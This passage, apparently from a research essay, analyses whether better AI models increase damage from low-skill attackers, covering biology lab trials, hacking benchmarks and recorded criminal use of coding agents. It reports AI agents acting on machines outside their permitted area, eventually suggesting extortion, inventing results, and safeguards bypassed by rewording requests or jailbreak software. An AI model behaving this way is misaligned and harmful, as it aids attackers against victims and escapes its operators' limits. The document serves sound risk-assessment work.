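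Partial progress also suggests a small benefit. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates could be due to chance (p = 0.059), though it was larger among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% with models and 62.5% without).

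Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a hand movement or a healthy dish of cells looks like. People with models thought less of the models' help by the end, while people without them grew more convinced that models would have helped. Participants who used models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or know what to ask next. An expert could catch the same mistake and still use the rest of the advice.

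### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

According to METR's account of the trial, finding out what went wrong would require somebody to go through hundreds of pages of conversation and notice where the models had given bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports such an analysis of one task by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer. If they chose wrongly, the experiment would fail however well they carried it out.

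In the original count, 60 people in the group with models reached this stage and 56 of them chose the right materials, but only 12 went on to succeed. It looked as though almost everyone had a good plan but most failed for lack of practical skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials, some right and some wrong. According to the laboratory notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the right materials with the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the practical step was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%.

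Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, because people who planned badly might also have been clumsier in the laboratory. A wrong plan also does not prove that a model gave wrong advice, since the participant could have misread a good answer or asked a poor question. But the transcripts show that the models often gave bad advice, which at least partly explains the trial's weak result.

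The team then compared the models of mid-2025 with those of 2026. The newer models no longer made several of the serious mistakes, and they answered badly written prompts much more reliably.

Comparing how models handle the problems that the same novices faced comes close to keeping the user fixed and changing only the model. A new trial would recruit new people, who have had another year's practice with chatbots, so better results could come from better users. The improvement on poor prompts is especially relevant because a fixed-skill attacker may never learn to write good ones. If newer models depend less on good prompts, the attacker can use a larger share of the models' ability, and damage per successful attack could grow faster than capability.

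Comparing models' answers can't show what a person would have done with a better one. If a newer model answers the opening question differently, the rest of the old conversation no longer applies, because the novice would have asked something else next. Some novices would have doubted the correct advice, as many did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, and others would have followed it but made a mistake carrying it out. Measuring how often each happens takes another laboratory trial, which Rodriguez and colleagues still left to future studies in November 2026.

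If such a trial found a fivefold uplift in laboratory success, forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* would associate it with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### The same written task with successive models

Anthropic has already compared models on written plans. It gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, up to 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The table gives the average number of critical failures per plan for people using three successive models, and for the newest model working as an agent.

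| Who wrote the plan | Plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

People with similar training did somewhat better with the newest model, but results did not improve with every new model. The apparent drop may mean little, because the groups were small and the one using Opus 4.5 could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The agent did at least as well as the biologists who used the same model, which suggests that their training added little to the written plan.

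No plan would have worked. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6. A fall from about six failures to four means the advice improved, but if an attacker needs a plan with none, damage would rise only when a model removed the last obstacle, as in the earlier fraud example.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Even with a perfect plan, an unskilled person still has to do the practical work. Many people are reassured that this work requires tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people learn by experience and find hard to put into words. If a novice can learn this only in a laboratory, a model that communicates in text should be of limited help.

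Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the supposed barrier lumps easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to carry out a documented procedure reliably in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual describes. They accept that this kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills. They add that many people already have those skills, since American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

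The Active Site trial provides some evidence for each side. More than half of the people without models learned to grow cells successfully, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks. Of the 29 people with models who had a workable plan for the task that Rodriguez and colleagues studied, 17 still failed.

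Most students with biology degrees had teachers and classmates to correct them, but the trial's participants did not. A lone attacker would be more like the participants, and would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out. But eight weeks is short by Jia and colleagues' own estimates. The low completion rate shows that novices rarely learn this work quickly on their own, but it is weaker evidence about someone who keeps practising for a year.

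The two sides disagree less about expert judgement, which current models still only partly supply. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records available at 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

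That result suggests one way an experienced user gets more from the same model. A biologist might supply the missing sentence without thinking about it, while a novice wouldn't know that anything was missing. The gap could close if models learned to find the decisive point themselves. Each agent also attempted each task only once, so a persistent user might do better even now.

### Whether the model replaces the user's skill

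Some of the strongest evidence that a model can replace specialised knowledge comes from an exercise that Anthropic reported in June 2026. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using language models. The pairs used Claude Mythos 5 to design ways to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility.

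Six pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion, and none of these people were unskilled. The generalists knew biology, and their partners knew how to direct the model. The exercise suggests that a model can make up for missing specialist knowledge when the user has general scientific training and a partner skilled at directing it.

In other tests of the same model, expertise still helped. On chemistry tasks, people with more scientific knowledge gained more capability from it, although non-experts also did better with it than with the internet alone. Testers found that the model stated invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones, and that they could tell them apart only by recalculating them, which experts can do but novices usually can't. When five teams of non-experts used the model to plan imaginary biological catastrophes, every plan had at least one critical gap.

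Testers of the earlier Mythos Preview reported that the model helped users most in the subjects they knew least about. One tester cautioned that people may not notice a model's errors outside their own field. The same problem affects any study that relies on users' reports of how much a model helped them.

By September 2026, Anthropic judged that its models could replace some skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. The company did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new type. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that several of the weaknesses behind that judgement remained. These conclusions come from the company's own tests and don't include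 a success rate for beginners in a laboratory.

Skill and model capability therefore seem to be mostly substitutes when the work is finding information and making plans, but complements when someone has to spot a confident error or work by hand. In the Active Site trial, 60 people with models reached the planning stage of the task that Rodriguez and colleagues studied. Of these, 48% had a workable plan, and 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded in the laboratory. The overall success rate was the product of the two, or 20%.

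Suppose that a better model gives all 60 a workable plan, while their success rate in the laboratory stays at 41%. Overall success then roughly doubles, from 20% to 41%. If harm follows only from completed work, the average damage each time an attacker gets past the safeguards also doubles, which would offset a halving of the chance of getting past them. After that, even better plans would add nothing, and damage would grow further only if models taught practical skills well or machines took over the manual work. Tasks that can be done entirely at a computer have no such practical step to limit the attacker.

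## When the model does the work: hacking tests and recorded attacks

Breaking into a company's network is one of these tasks. An agent that can run commands can in principle carry out every step, from finding a weak machine to copying the data out. Damage should then follow the best-shot rule and rise with the model's ability, unless directing the agent takes real knowledge of hacking.

In 2026 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published two studies of the same hacking challenges, first with people using chatbots and then with an agent working almost alone. The results were very different, but the studies differed in more than the model used.

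### People with chatbots

AISI commissioned the first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which came out in May. It describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, ranging from novices to people with a technical background. They attempted "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The exercises formed three attack chains, each covering an operation from start to finish. Half the participants could use leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

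Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a whole chain, whatever their skill level. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate for novices was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it. For technical participants, the difference was 5 points.

An 18-point gap between small groups can arise by chance. If half of the participants were novices, with about 39 in each group, the margin of error on the difference could be as wide as 22 points in either direction. The trial is weak evidence either way on whether AI helped novices on the easiest chain. The results on the harder chains are more informative. If almost nobody with AI finished them, chatbots of that generation cannot have made such operations feasible for many people.

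What help novices got came mostly on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, but helped less with the later work. This fits the earlier formula in which the weakest step limits the result, since a beginner who gets past the early steps with a chatbot's help still has to carry out the hard ones.

Safeguards also hindered the people with AI. Half of them had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measures access and skill together, whereas Active Site's laboratory trial used models without their usual filters.

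### The same challenges with an agent

A month later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solved all of the challenges. The researchers wrote simple prompts with no meaningful knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
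| Models | GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Form | Chatbot | Agent |
| Who gave the orders | 157 participants, half of them with AI | The researchers |
| Time on the harder challenges | Up to eight hours | Under an hour each |
| Result on the harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | All solved |

Running the models on the whole set cost less than $20. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out operations that both novices and fairly advanced users failed to complete a few months earlier. If an operation causes damage only when completed, this is the kind of sudden jump that occurs when a model removes the last obstacle.

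Both studies used the same challenges, so easier tasks can't explain the difference. But the newer models were also run as agents instead of chatbots. A chatbot's user has to enter each command and report the result back, while an agent does this itself. To separate the two effects, RAND would have had to run the 2025 models as agents too. Anthropic's records of banned accounts, discussed below, show that criminals were already using Claude Code in 2025, so the chatbot trial may have underestimated what that year's models could do for a novice. If so, comparing the two studies overstates how much the newer models added.

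The attacker needs no more skill whether the gain comes from the model or from the software around it, so the source makes no difference to them. But it matters for predicting the next gain, because people can switch from chatbots to agents only once, while models may keep improving for years.

The person using the model also changed, from a novice to a researcher who knows what a successful attack looks like. Researchers can keep their expertise out of a prompt, but they still recognise when the agent has gone wrong or merely stalled. A real novice might interrupt a working attack or accept a false report of success. Some people may also fail to install the agent, although Sperisen and colleagues point out that chatbots can help with that. We still lack an experiment that gives the newer agent to novices like those in the first trial.

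One model also built on progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system, so at least some of the recorded times and costs are lower than for an attack from scratch. Nobody was defending the practice systems, so an agent could act conspicuously or repeat its mistakes without consequence, whereas a company's security staff might notice and shut it out.

### Successive models with no person involved

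UK AISI's own tests come closer to isolating the model's effect. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. One imitates a company and takes 32 steps to attack, and the other imitates an industrial control system, the kind that runs a factory or power plant, and takes seven. The agents worked without human help, and each model had the same budget of tokens, the small pieces of text models read and write.

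With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the company attack. Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before. Between these two models, the average doubled about every seven months, a pace that can't continue much longer on this test because it has only 32 steps.

The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. A human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and about 8 for the remaining ten, so counting steps makes the agent look closer to finishing than it was. On the industrial network, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none completed more than three.

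Partial progress matters more here than in the written virology plans, where one critical failure ruins the procedure. An intruder who never reaches the centre of a network may still steal data from its outer parts. But nobody knows how much damage each step adds, so a sixfold increase in steps doesn't imply a sixfold increase in losses.

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens also increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, and UK AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. A 59% gain would raise an average of 9.8 steps to about 15.6. The operator needs more money to do this, but no technical knowledge. Because the gains are logarithmic, however, each further gain of the same size costs ten times as much as the last.

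These results quickly became dated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. By June, Sperisen and colleagues were citing AISI's tests of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as a sign that simulated networks without defenders might soon be too easy to be informative.

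### Skilled people working with an agent

None of these tests shows whether a person adds anything to a capable agent. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure this with penetration testers, people whom organisations authorise to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In November 2026, the researchers paired 40 testers by experience and randomly chose one of each pair to work with an agent. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of a practice network. The agent was Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model the researchers picked partly because it rarely refuses such work. They also let the agent attack the network once on its own.

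| Result per participant | People alone | People with the agent | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found one in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Average actions outside the permitted area | 0.4 | 25 | 73 |

The person with the agent outscored their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs. The agent alone scored higher still, but it never got beyond the outer part of the network, while 65% of the people working with it did. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and agents together can reach places that neither usually reaches alone. If so, skill and capability would be substitutes when finding weaknesses on exposed machines and complements when getting deeper into the network.

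A single run is weak evidence for that conclusion. If the agent alone had the same 65% chance of getting inside as the people who used it, it would fail on a single attempt 35% of the time. The recordings are better evidence that human skill matters. The 20 people with the agent intervened 1,131 times, or about once every eight and a half minutes. In nearly half of these interventions, they told the agent what to do next, and the largest share came after it had gained a foothold. A beginner could intervene just as often but would have a poorer idea of what the agent should do next.

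The highest individual score was 158, by someone working without AI, while the best score with the agent was 135. So the model raised the typical tester well above their usual level, but not to the level of the best tester working without it. Since all the participants were experienced and used the same model, the study can't show how much a novice would gain or whether the gain grows from one model to the next.

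Fifteen of the 20 people with the agent also took actions against machines they had no permission to touch, compared with two of the 20 without it. Four people took most of these actions. An authorised tester has reasons to stop an agent from doing this, but a criminal may not care. Agents could therefore cause harm that the attacker neither asked for nor profits from.

Evidence conflicts on whether novices or experts gain more from agents. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, in which 120 teams used agents and 958 didn't. Experienced teams became much more productive, while less skilled teams had weaker results. RAND's first trial found a larger gain for novices. The contest did not assign agents at random, so the teams that used them may have differed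 in other ways, and the RAND difference could be due to chance.

### An amateur and 14 companies

The most complete record of criminals hacking with AI agents comes from an attacker who took over a server and ran stolen copies of two coding agents on it. The server's owner downloaded the attacker's files before cleaning the machine and gave them to OALABS, a group of malware researchers. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 recorded sessions, including the attacker's prompts and the agents' reasoning, and presents evidence of breaches at 14 or more companies.

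The attacker seems to have had little skill. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that Claude worked from what investigators called "vague, low-skill prompts": it worked out what to do, wrote the necessary programs and collected the data. The attacker also asked the agent to improve a CV that gave their full name and education, which helped the investigators identify them.

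The attacker did most of the work with Claude Opus 4.5 and a little with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. Both were at least one generation behind the best models when OALABS wrote its report. Across all those sessions, the safeguards recorded only ten policy violations, nine for Claude and one for Codex. The attacker lied about the purpose of the work and usually got past a refusal by rewording the request. Professional testers honestly make much the same requests, so harmful and harmless requests can look alike to the agents.

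The companies' losses are much less clear. The attacker took data and login details, but Help Net Security reports that the logs don't confirm that the attacker made money from any of it. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* adds that an attempt to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency failed. Most of the agents' refusals came when the attacker asked how to profit from the stolen data, although they eventually made suggestions, including extortion. The case resembles the earlier example of a fraud in which the model can plan and program but can't collect the money. An agent that got better only at breaking in might have let the attacker breach more companies without earning much more, though each victim would still have borne the cost of the breach.

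### The operator called BabidiGhost

Five months later the security company SOCRadar published two reports on a French-speaking criminal it calls BabidiGhost. It described the operator's skill as low in the first report and low to moderate in the second. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) recounts orders typed in misspelled French, including one that asked the agent for cryptocurrency keys "or whatever". The agent wrote its own tools and changed its approach when a defence blocked it, without waiting for instructions.

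ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn't* (2026) summarises the first report, which covers nine days in November 2026. The operator gave 1,801 orders, and the agent sent 5,779 requests to its model. Only 41 refusals remained (0.7% of requests) because the agent ran inside software built to overcome refusals. A much more skilled group had used the same software before, so this operator benefited from other people's jailbreaking skill.

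SOCRadar examined 14 of the operator's more than 50 targets in detail:

| Outcome | Targets |
|---|---|
| Breached | 2 |
| Partly breached | 3 |
| Resisted | 4 |
| Scouted only | 5 |

The stolen material included an insurer's customer database and about 8.6 gigabytes of files from Belgian municipalities. Ordinary precautions such as a second login step stopped the agent at several other targets. One cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 of the agent's attack programs.

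The model's provider cut off the operator's access on 14 November, but the operator was still giving orders on 25 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026). SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reports that the agent used a second server to take over 1,093 copies of Metabase, a program companies use to view their databases, in four weeks. The agent tried 19,979 Metabase servers and succeeded on about one in 18. The operation also delivered 7,647 emails demanding payment of a fake fine and captured at least seven payment cards.

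The recorded bill for using the model was about $27, or roughly two and a half cents per server. The model was a "flash" version, meaning small and cheap, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. SOCRadar found no previously unknown software flaws in the operation. Every success depended on a weakness the victim had left unfixed, such as an old software flaw or a weak password.

This is evidence both for and against the claim that damage grows with the model's capability. The operator needed neither great skill nor a leading model, so the third premise held for this kind of attack at a level of capability that cheap models already have. But a stronger model would have helped only if it could breach servers that this one could not. More than 18,000 of the Metabase servers withstood the agent, and a model able to discover new flaws might have compromised some of them. If most were up to date and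 had no flaw that either model could exploit, the extra capability would have added little.

The agent's autonomy is easier to establish than the victims' financial losses. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a single operator breached nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The operator's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands by the AI, or about five per prompt. The operator reached tax records, patient files and electoral systems. Neither case has a reliable estimate of those losses, and a count of records or servers is a poor substitute because the theft of one password can cost victims more than the copying of a million addresses.

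### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's records of banned users are valuable because single cases can't show a trend. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, and scores each from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the person's intentions, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more reflect how much the model and the way the person used it could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 reflect actual or possible consequences.

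The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. More low- and mid-skilled people were using Claude for operations inside a victim's network, which only a small group of high-risk attackers had done earlier. Guru and colleagues come very close to the claim about fixed-skill attackers when they write that attackers are drifting towards riskier activities "without requiring the actors themselves to become any more skilled".

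However, the score counts possible consequences as well as actual ones, so it doesn't measure loss. It also gives points for the model's capacity to help, so a better model might raise the score even if no victim suffered more. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may explain part of the rise. The analysis also compares two groups of accounts rather than following the same attackers through the year, so the mix of people behind the accounts may have changed.

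Users' skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), explaining about 8% of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users used about 16 hacking techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The number of techniques is a poor measure of how well someone used them. Claude graded users' skill from their prompts and tools, so a beginner whose agent does expert work may look more skilled than they are.

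*Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, uses logs that attackers left behind to argue nearly the opposite, that an attacker's skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. In one case, someone with little understanding of programming got a working attack tool but had to keep persuading the model to fix it. In another, an experienced bulk emailer who programmed poorly had an AI build an entire mailing system, but a substantial share of the recorded work went into repairing faults the AI had introduced. Highly skilled attackers built far better systems.

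The two views can be reconciled. The account with the maximum score in Anthropic's data belonged to a state-sponsored espionage group that the company exposed in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users, but stood out for its software, which let Claude Code carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human input. Building such software takes skill, as Talos would expect, but BabidiGhost shows that a less skilled person can then run it. Less skilled attackers may therefore soon be able to use even the most dangerous tools that skilled ones create.

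Even the espionage case is disputed. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that some independent researchers doubted that current agents could do what Anthropic described. Only a few of the dozens of attempted intrusions succeeded, and the company published too little detail for outsiders to check the rest of its account.

### Careless attackers and missing comparisons

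Investigators found most of these operations because the attackers made mistakes. The amateur ran agents on a machine that its owner could search, and BabidiGhost left a folder open to the internet with every order in it. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026), which describes the theft of 737,793 payment cards from three companies, also relied on an exposed server. Attackers who hide their work well are less likely to appear in such reports, so the reports probably overstate amateurs' share of the problem.

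The published reports also leave out failures, which count towards the average damage per person who tries. Suppose one in 100 people who try what the amateur tried reaches 14 companies, and the other 99 give up without reaching any. The average is then 0.14 companies per person. If ten in 100 reached 14 companies, the average would be 1.4, but the published reports might look the same.

Those who publish the evidence also have a stake in what it shows. SOCRadar sells services that watch for leaked data and exposed systems. Anthropic sells the models that attackers misuse, and wants to show both that it catches offenders and that its models are powerful. The editor of the OALABS report is a professional reverse engineer who has had legitimate work blocked by safeguards and argues against making them stricter. These interests don't make the findings false. The recovered logs are better evidence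 than a company's summary would be, but they can still be wrong. BabidiGhost's agent invented results at least once, so SOCRadar counted only results supported by other evidence.

The hardest question is what the attackers would have done without AI, or with an older model. Unskilled hackers have long used programs written by others. Public attack programs already existed for the Metabase flaws in the BabidiGhost case, so a patient operator might have taken over many of the same servers without an agent. The agent probably added more where it had to adapt to an unfamiliar network, but nobody has measured how much.

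The closest thing to a comparison of the same person over time is the case of a fraudster known as bandcampro. Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026) describes a mostly manual operation that began in 2021 and targeted followers of American conspiracy theories. According to Trend Micro, the security company that investigated the case, bandcampro began using a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini in September 2025 to write posts, run servers and guess victims' passwords. By then the fraudster had had years to gain experience and build an audience, which reached about 17,000 subscribers. Any rise in income from the fraud could therefore be due to experience and audience as well as the model. The comparison is also between using AI and mostly not using it, rather than between an older model and a newer one.

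Recovered logs would allow a closer test. Researchers could rebuild a network like one that BabidiGhost attacked and give the operator's recorded orders, including misspellings, to an older model and a newer one. The orders would fit less well once an agent did something the original agent hadn't, but the operator's skill would be exactly the same for both models.

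## Whether better help becomes more damage

Even if such an experiment showed the newer model breaching twice as many servers on the same orders, the victims' losses might not double. In the earlier formula V = m × r × u × d, m × r × u is the help that reaches the attacker, and d is the damage that each unit of help causes. If other obstacles or better defences halve d while the help doubles, damage per success stays the same. Some of the damage might also have happened anyway, if the attacker could have got similar help without a jailbreak.

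### Steps that better help leaves unchanged

One example is a fraud with three steps, in which the fraudster has to deceive the victim, get the payment past the victim's bank, and withdraw the money before anyone freezes the account. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Step | With the old model | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive the victim | 10% | 100% |
| Get the payment past the bank | 20% | 20% |
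| Withdraw the money in time | 50% | 50% |
| Complete the fraud | 1% | 10% |

A model that deceives every victim makes the fraud ten times as likely to succeed. Nine attempts in ten still fail, and further improvement in deception doesn't help.

Raising one step's probability of success from p to 1 multiplies the overall chance of success by 1/p, whatever the other steps are. If the bank let through only 2% of payments, the new model would raise the fraudster's chance from 0.1% to 1%, still a tenfold increase. A bottleneck elsewhere therefore keeps damage low and eventually stops its growth, but until then damage can grow as fast as it would without the bottleneck. The least skilled attackers also gain the most. A fraudster who could already deceive 80% of victims would go from 8% to 10%, the same final chance as the beginner.

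The evidence for this objection is strongest in biology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that access to information may not be a major barrier to biological attacks, and that measures against later steps may work better. In the laboratory trial described earlier, most novices who had a workable plan still failed.

In software, an obstacle that stops one model may not stop the next. No model that AISI had tested by February 2026 got past the third of seven steps in its simulated attack on an industrial control system. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a new version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed that attack in three of ten attempts and the 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten. As before, neither network had active defenders.

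Defenders can also use bottlenecks to decide where to concentrate. If the bank in the example let through 2% of fraudulent payments instead of 20%, it would cancel the whole effect of the new model, even if people were just as easy to deceive.

### Help the attacker could get without a jailbreak

The marginal damage of a jailbreak depends on the attacker's best alternative. Kapoor and colleagues developed a framework for this kind of comparison, in which analysts name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what the new model adds, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state their assumptions. They checked seven studies of misuse against this framework and found six incomplete.

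They reached different conclusions in their two examples. They judged that open-weight models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the models too. But they found that the models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because non-experts could use them to make images of a specific person. In the first case, they assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, which is much less safe to assume now than in early 2024.

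Kapoor and colleagues asked what open-weight models offer beyond search engines and closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Someone deciding whether to jailbreak a closed model could instead use an open-weight model, which is usually less capable but has refusals that are easy to remove.

Suppose the best closed models double in capability every six months and open-weight models stay six months behind. The open-weight model then always has half the capability of the closed one. How much damage a jailbreak adds depends on how damage grows with capability. In this table, each doubling of capability either adds one unit of damage or doubles the damage.

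| Month | One unit per doubling: closed / open-weight | What the jailbreak adds | Damage doubles: closed / open-weight | What the jailbreak adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 / 1 | 1 | 2 / 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 / 2 | 1 | 4 / 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 / 3 | 1 | 8 / 4 | 4 |
| 18 | 5 / 4 | 1 | 16 / 8 | 8 |

If damage grows by one unit at a time, the jailbreak always adds one unit, which is half of the total at the start but only a fifth after 18 months. If damage doubles, the jailbreak always adds half of a growing total. For any lag L and doubling time T, its share in the doubling case is

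share = 1 − 2^(−L/T)

A shorter lag makes a jailbreak less useful, and faster progress makes it more useful.

### How far open-weight models lag

Several groups have estimated the real lag by finding which earlier closed model an open-weight model matches. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared hacking ability in mid-2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The lags for CAISI come from the release dates of the models it judged similar. *Open-weight models* collects estimates from the research group Epoch AI, and *How far behind are open models* combines 17 tests.

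| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| CAISI | General capability | about 6 |
| CAISI | Hacking | about 4 |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 |

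The last two rows suggest that public tests may overstate open-weight models' abilities, perhaps because some of the questions end up in their training data. AISI, however, thinks it slightly underestimated these models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. It had found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap was closing.

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model could complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. With that doubling time, a jailbreak gets 45% of the total in the doubling case if the lag is four months, and 64% if it is seven. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the company Lyptus Research found that the doubling time and the lag were both 5.7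 months, which gives exactly half. These percentages only illustrate how the lag matters, because nobody has shown that a model able to do twice as long a task does twice the damage.

Progress is also less regular than a fixed doubling time implies. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Right after such a jump, jailbreaking the best closed model adds more than usual to what an attacker can do. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will catch up.

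Attackers consider more than capability. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that the risk of exposure helped keep attackers away from the best closed models, a risk that an open-weight model removes. An open-weight model may also be cheaper. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. A careful attacker might therefore prefer a somewhat weaker open-weight model, though others, like the amateur who breached 14 companies, are less careful. If an attacker does prefer the open-weight model, jailbreaking the closed one adds even less than the gap in capability suggests.

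Total damage can still grow. In the doubling case above, attackers who never jailbreak a closed model cause 1 unit of damage at the start and 8 units after 18 months, because the open-weight models they exploit instead also improve. The existence of substitutes is a good reason to expect less from any one company's safeguards, but not to expect total losses to be bounded. A developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards needs to know how much damage a jailbreak of its own model adds, while a hospital deciding how much to spend on security needs to know the total.

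### Attack and defence as both sides invest more

Defenders can use better AI models too, so the outcome depends on which side gains more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict, using a function that turns each side's investment into a chance of success. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, further investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

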